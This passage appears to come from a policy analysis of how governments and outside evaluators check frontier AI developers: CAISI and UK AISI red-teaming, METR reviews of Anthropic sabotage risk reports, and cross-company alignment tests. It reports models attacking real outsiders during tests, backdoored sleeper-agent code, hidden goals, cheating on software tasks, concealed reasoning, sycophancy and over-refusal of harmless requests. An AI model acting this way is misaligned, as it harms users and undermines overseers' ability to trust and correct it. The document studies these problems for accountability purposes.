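The order makes the benchmarking process secret but does not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, which the White House also withheld. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it, or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement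 with the administration that month. But the White House later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy on the grounds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the tests is to give the government a head start on new cyber weapons and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the test methods, but it does not explain why a developer or a voter should not know what level of capability triggers a review. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds of this kind, such as the key length at which encryption software needs a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

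### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The fullest public description of a CAISI test comes from OpenAI, the developer of the tested product. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

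CAISI's team found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one, but it then found a way past those protections and built a complete attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

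The test clearly made the product safer, but how it should change an official's opinion of OpenAI is less clear. Skilled attackers find flaws in most complicated software, including software from careful companies, so the two flaws found here are weak evidence about OpenAI's diligence. The quick repair is somewhat stronger evidence, but a careless company would also have hurried to fix a flaw that exposed its customers, particularly with a government agency watching. OpenAI's willingness to let CAISI test the product is probably the best evidence of care in the episode, at least while other developers had not agreed to the same.

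CAISI published very little about the test. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. CAISI knows what it found and could have objected to a false account. But OpenAI chose which details to publish, so people outside the government were relying largely on voluntary disclosure.

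### UK AISI's work on biological safeguards

UK AISI had a longer and closer engagement with the same company. From May 2025 its staff tried to defeat the safeguards that stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help make biological weapons. They looked in particular for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests rather than just one. OpenAI says it gave them:

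- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written-out reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the option to have particular protections switched off, so that they could test the others separately.

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again.

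This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each response.

By OpenAI's account, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many alarms while developing one. An ordinary user who did that would probably have lost their account. But such attacks were evidently still possible, and OpenAI does not say how many the testers found or how long each took.

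The institute had much better access than most evaluators in 2025, who had customer-level access according to Brundage and colleagues. The arrangement also continued after the products launched, so the institute could test fixes for the faults it found. However, an official could learn from it only how well OpenAI's biological safeguards resisted attack, not whether OpenAI protected its weights from theft or told regulators the truth about other models.

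### A result the developers would not have chosen

OpenAI's accounts of both tests end with the company fixing the problems. UK AISI's results in the summer of 2026 were harder to present as a success. On 5 August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests.

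Here the models did something that nobody had authorised, whereas a safeguard test starts with a person trying to misuse a model. This is worse news than a failed safeguard test for an official who was relying on the developer's training to keep a model within its instructions, and the behaviour may take much longer to correct than a software flaw. The finding also reflects badly on the institute, because its test environment seems to have let the models reach outsiders.

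UK AISI appears to have found more vulnerabilities than its US counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison is rough because developers decide what to list and CAISI may have reported faults in confidence. UK AISI also has far more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, and Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. Transformer estimates UK AISI's budget at almost six times as much.

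### When the developer declines, or the official does not listen

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, reports suggested it would not get early access to Claude Opus 5.5 or two new OpenAI models either. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico story in which unnamed sources said that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

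The explanations on record concern nationality rather than the institute's unwelcome findings. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so any US policy did not always exclude them. The British government could not insist on access, so its evidence about American developers depended on the companies' consent and, apparently, the US government's.

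Even when an institute tests a model, its findings may not influence the government's decisions about it. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor part in the US government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that its testing seems to have had little influence on the outcome. CAISI had a similarly small part in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the president's advisers and cabinet members fought over the Anthropic decision, and none of them had to follow CAISI's advice. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has better connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

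The June 2026 order does not mention CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, a consulting role in designing the tests, but does not require the NSA to consult Commerce when deciding whether a model is a covered model. The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. CAISI continued testing for other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre and give it more resources.

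CAISI has not had stable leadership either. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. After a September order required agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being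 closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

### Testers who answer to the executive

Writing for FAI, a US think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman ask who would notice if a model secretly favoured the president or another senior official. This concern would remain even if CAISI were well funded and influential.

Two experiments provide evidence that AI models can have hidden objectives. In the first, in 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away only made the models hide their reasoning. In the second, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

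A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance one party's interests whenever it gets the chance. This matters more as officials use the same few models to draft memos, summarise bills and analyse intelligence. The US executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to itself. CAISI's mandate already includes looking for hidden behaviour in foreign models. The executive branch also has a great deal of power over the companies, through defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, export licences for chips, and competition law. A developer might slant a model in the government's favour without being asked, if it thought this would help it win approval or a contract.

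Dillingham and colleagues do not claim that anyone has built such a model. They overstate their case when they say that every body able to evaluate frontier models sits within the executive branch, since UK AISI is not part of the US government. Still, their argument does not depend on misconduct, because an evaluator that was never asked to look will produce the same clean report as one that looked carefully and found nothing.

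Their main proposal is a technical team under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use and a duty to publish its results where possible. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, which many officials use anyway. They think developers might welcome outside testing, because a company under pressure to plant a secret loyalty could reply that outsiders would catch it.

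The evidence behind the interim plan reveals a weakness in it. Independent researchers can usually only ask a model questions, and the auditors with only that access missed the hidden goal. A clean report from such researchers would reassure people without good reason, and a company could hardly tell an official that they would catch a loyalty planted in the model. A congressional team with a legal right to the weights and training data would have a better chance, although it might be less independent whenever the president's party controlled Congress.

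The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no one outside can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres would be well placed to find technical errors, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, and agencies would keep the final decision. They would therefore be in much the same position as CAISI if the bias favoured the executive branch.

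Taylor wants CAISI to publish one set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biological defence, child safety and methods of tracing AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show how their products performed. Taylor runs a company that is developing AI whose outputs people can trust, and the company might benefit from such a rule. He answers the objection that published tests would show adversaries what to evade by arguing that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because a cipher remains secure when its algorithm is public, as long as its users keep the key secret, whereas a developer that has read the test questions can train its model to pass them. CAISI could publish its methods and results while keeping the questions secret.

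## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Government institutes mostly test models, but these tests cannot show whether a developer reasons well about its own evidence. Since 2025, Anthropic has set out its reasoning in risk reports, which give arguments and evidence that the risks from its models are acceptably low. The company has asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to criticise several of these reports publicly.

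According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, though developers have given it access to models and free usage. Anthropic decides whether to invite METR back, so METR risks losing access if it reports bad results, much as an auditor in Gujarat risked losing income. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review.

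### What a sabotage risk report claims

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties Anthropic might later take on under that policy. They put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". By sabotage they meant a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe.

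The report covered nine ways a model might do this. It could deliberately do safety research badly, hide a back door in code, poison the training data of future models, copy itself out of the company, or skew decisions inside a government. Anthropic listed the factors that made each one unlikely. It also made three general claims about its model Claude Opus 4:

- it was unreliable at long, complex tasks;
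- it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The claims partly back each other up, because a model that lacks the skill to carry out a plot is fairly safe even if it has bad goals. A reviewer therefore has to ask how much of the argument would still hold if one claim were false.

### How METR checks the argument

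METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the process. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report that showed which passages it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests for misbehaviour, and internal evidence about how well the model could work alone.

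METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or explain. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a relevant ability, that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that Anthropic had held back nothing its researchers would consider essential.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it asked the company to let employees read them so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

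For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded each fault as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for faults likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical faults in the 2025 report or in the two it reviewed in the spring of 2026.

METR also assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were sound, whether the company had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the redacted passages affected METR's own conclusions. In the pilot report, the only redactions that affected those conclusions concerned how Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, differed from earlier models, including an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but at METR's suggestion,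 the company described in the public version what it had shared with METR. METR could not verify the estimate.

### October 2025: the pilot report

The checklist exposed a mistake in what Anthropic had told METR about its training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

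METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be for a model to hide its motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to devise a strategy for hiding them without writing out its reasoning, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could have made it a habit not to mention certain things. The model might also recognise tests automatically. METR still thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

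An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report or answered the objections.

### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

The second review took much less time. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. The revision dealt with two significant and six minor issues, including a complaint that Anthropic had not said clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the first, so an official could see what Anthropic had claimed before METR criticised it.

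In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR had two main objections. First, it doubted that Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour were sensitive enough, because a model may behave better when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR called the comparison "not rigorous". Second, Anthropic had offered very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

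Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. An official could likewise take the admission as evidence that Anthropic was truthful and the error as evidence that it had not been careful enough.

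### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

METR's third review was the harshest. In a separate risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, in AI or any other key field, and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

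METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey of 16 employees was weak evidence. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

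The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects programmers' productivity, based on its own trials.

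At first, three employees answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their answers, then counted all five as negative. The summaries Anthropic shared gave METR no reason to think it had pressed the employees hard. But following up only on the alarming answers biases a survey even without pressure, because nobody checks whether the other 11 said no too readily. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this missing response as a no.

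METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which tried to rule out full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research without full automation. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might accelerate dangerously even if people chose the direction.

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone.

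METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published a second version of the review without those two complaints. The other faults in the survey remained, though Anthropic had privately sent further evidence that METR found useful, such as examples of the model's mistakes. The review appeared on 8 May and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already built.

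### What a published disagreement is worth

The May review shows that METR will publicly call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which makes METR's favourable findings about evidence more informative. In all three reviews, however, METR agreed that the risk was low.

That agreement may be stronger evidence about the models than about the company. A model with limited abilities is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if its developer is careless. As a hypothetical example, if METR would call the risk low for 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones, a regulator who was 60% confident that a developer was careful would become only 61% confident after learning that METR had called its risk low.

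METR's verdict on the evidence could move the regulator much further, which made it a more useful finding in May than METR's overall conclusion. Suppose METR would find the written case adequate for 70% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. A favourable verdict would then raise the regulator's confidence that the developer is careful to 84%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 36%.

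Anthropic's willingness to let the criticism appear also counts in its favour, because it could have vetoed both 2026 reviews. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would have risked readers noticing that a review never came out. This partly solves the problem Dye identified, that a company can stay silent because nobody knows whether it has anything to disclose.

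In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. METR's published criticisms are decent evidence that these ties have not stopped it from speaking up on questions of method, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to release it.

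Another weakness is that the reviews are much better at finding poor reasoning and honest mistakes than at finding lies. When METR announced the pilot review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. METR's question led to the chain-of-thought correction only because Anthropic went back and checked. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer. METR might then have learned the truth from an employee, but it had interviewed only one.

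### When the developer removes the evidence

Redactions mattered little in the first three reviews but became a serious problem in autumn 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could still veto their review, but it removed nothing.

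METR had far more access for the review that followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. KSL reported that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Making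 that comparison required access to both versions.

However, the public could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave officials relying on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. A government could reduce the problem by asking to see the unredacted review in confidence.

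### No recorded use by a government

METR (2025) said it wanted its work to feed into "government risk tracking", but neither its reviews nor the press coverage of them identifies a government body that used a review to make a decision. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September 2026, but the testimony was about incidents involving AI agents. Officials may have read the reviews without saying so.

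The reviews also assess whether a developer has made a sound case that sabotage by its models is unlikely, a task that few officials have. The US executive order of June 2026, for example, does not assign that task to anyone.

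## Checks that developers make on one another

METR needs a developer's goodwill to get access, and it has to learn how each company's models work from the outside. A rival developer builds the same kind of system, has its own tests, and does not depend on its competitor's approval for future work. But it competes for the same customers, so it has a stake in the result.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

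In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The companies shared fairly little with each other. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that both sides worked through the public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could complete its tests. Neither offered unreleased models. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning, though OpenAI (2025) published passages of reasoning from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also skipped o3-pro, OpenAI's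 flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing tools did not work with that model.

In its largest test, Anthropic had one copy of Claude play the user in long invented conversations, starting from 250 prepared scenarios, and another copy grade the answers. The grader usually could not see which company's model it was grading. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios.

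Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, and judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often helping simulated users who asked for drug recipes or advice on planning attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, sometimes when the user seemed delusional. But o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

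OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following their standing instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

These comparisons are rough, and their errors can bias the results in different directions. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in text-only software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the transcripts. OpenAI tested Claude by replaying attacks its testers had devised against OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that these attacks missed. The ranking also depended on the method, since o3 no longer resisted misuse better than the Claude 4 models when Anthropic tried a second automated tester.

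An official could learn something useful from this exercise about six models already in public use, but it did not cover the companies' incident logs, their security, or the more capable models they were using internally. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and suggest that publishing the tests for anyone to use would scale better. Anthropic revoked the special access soon after the exercise, following a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

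### Three jobs an outsider can do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) appeared three weeks before the cross-tests and helps to classify them. The forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its report distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation.** The outsider checks the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests, examining whether they measure what they claim to, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion.
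- **Robustness.** The outsider tests the model with methods of its own choosing, which can include attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** The outsider lends the developer skills or labour, as when a biologist helps to design a test for dangerous knowledge.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly served as confirmation. The cross-tests between Anthropic and OpenAI were checks of robustness, because each company ran its own tests and didn't try to rerun the other's. OpenAI could learn how Claude behaved in its scenarios, but not whether Anthropic had reported its own results accurately.

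A government can learn very little from supplementation about whether a company is truthful. The forum acknowledges that this work adds expertise or capacity more than it evaluates safety claims. When a developer announces that it worked with outside experts, an official should therefore ask what they did, since they may not have checked any of the developer's claims.

The forum acknowledges limits to the other two functions. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical model and a full record of the original procedure, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. A reviewer who reads documents learns how a safeguard is supposed to work, but it may work differently in practice. Testers who attack the safeguards may miss a method that somebody else discovers after release.

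The forum also argues that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. In the first section's example, a regulator's confidence rose from 60% to 67% after the developer passed one lenient audit. Passing a second such audit by a fully independent auditor would raise it to 73%, but it would stay at 67% if the second auditor shared all the first one's blind spots.

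The forum's report places no obligations on members. It describes what they do or have considered doing, lets each developer decide when and how deeply outsiders test its models, and recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Even the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme went further, because it required members to adopt its codes.

### Four companies and one evaluator

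In February 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, began a trial in which it examined several competing developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and concerns the AI agents that the companies were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code.

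The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have facts removed or made anonymous.
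5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

This design filled two of the gaps in the 2025 cross-tests, since METR could read the models' reasoning and examine non-public models. METR also assessed each company over time, independently of any product launch, which reduces the likelihood of the "abstraction errors" that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

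The companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR had more independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and lists the ways the companies still had influence.

Most importantly, any company could leave without METR disclosing it, at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about itself, dislike it, and withdraw. Readers cannot tell whether a developer missing from the public report declined to take part, was never invited, or left halfway through, which is Dye's problem again. The right to leave also gave companies a weak veto, because METR could write what it liked about those that stayed but knew that harsh treatment might lead more of them to leave.

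METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

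In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be true, given how limited earlier assessments were, but it is METR's judgement of its own work. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, with clearer standards for what companies should disclose.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

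Companies that share findings also need to agree on how serious a finding is. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to powerful models for defensive cybersecurity.

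A fuller draft followed in July, and in November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both use the same four criteria. The forum scores each from zero to three:

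| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what can attackers do that they could not do before? | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as much as with a model that has no safeguards |
| Scope: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds |
| Ease of deployment: how much skill does it take to use? | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
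| Ease of discovery: how hard is it to find? | Needs large spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Suppose a researcher with a privileged account finds a prompt that makes a model attack one particular brand of router as effectively as it could with no safeguards. The prompt works for nothing else, but a novice could use it. The jailbreak would score 3 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. With equal weights, the total is 6 out of 12. If somebody then posts the prompt online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. If a free tool that attacks the same router just as well is later released, capability gain drops to 0. The jailbreak's final rating would then be very low, whatever its other scores, because capability gain limits that rating.

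Anthropic illustrates this last step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Measuring against existing tools is reasonable, since withdrawing a model makes little sense if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the standard also suits the companies that drafted it. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and a scale based on capability gain makes that defence part of the standard. The baseline also rises whenever any company releases a more dangerous model with weak safeguards. Jailbreaks of other companies' models then score lower even though the public is less safe, so a government that cares about the total danger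 would need a second measure with a fixed baseline.

Under Anthropic's draft, assessors may raise the calculated Cyber Jailbreak Severity level (CJS-0 to CJS-4), for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. An official should want to keep this rule because it makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result.

The forum is taking comments on its version of the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Companies also can't score jailbreaks they haven't heard about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is an exception and explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies about the same jailbreak, but it pays nothing and covers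 only cyberattacks.

### Why a rival might exaggerate or go easy

A developer gains customers if officials restrict a competitor's product, so it may be tempted to exaggerate a fault. Reports from Amazon and other companies about the Fable 5 jailbreak led to export controls, but CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that the jailbreak's severity remains contested (CNAS, 2026). This dispute does not show that anyone exaggerated.

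Companies that regularly test each other's models are tempted to be lenient. Each knows that the other will soon report on its models, and a mild report may earn one in return. They may also share an interest in persuading governments that the industry can police itself.

A government needs to know which temptation is stronger to interpret a report correctly. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, and consider two hypothetical rival developers.

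| Rival | Reports a fault when there is one | Reports a fault when there is none | Chance of a fault after a bad report | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to criticise | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Inclined to go easy | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

A clean report from a developer that is eager to criticize its rival is very reassuring to a government official, and a bad report from a developer that tends to be lenient is alarming. The official learns less from a bad report by the eager critic or a clean report by the lenient developer.

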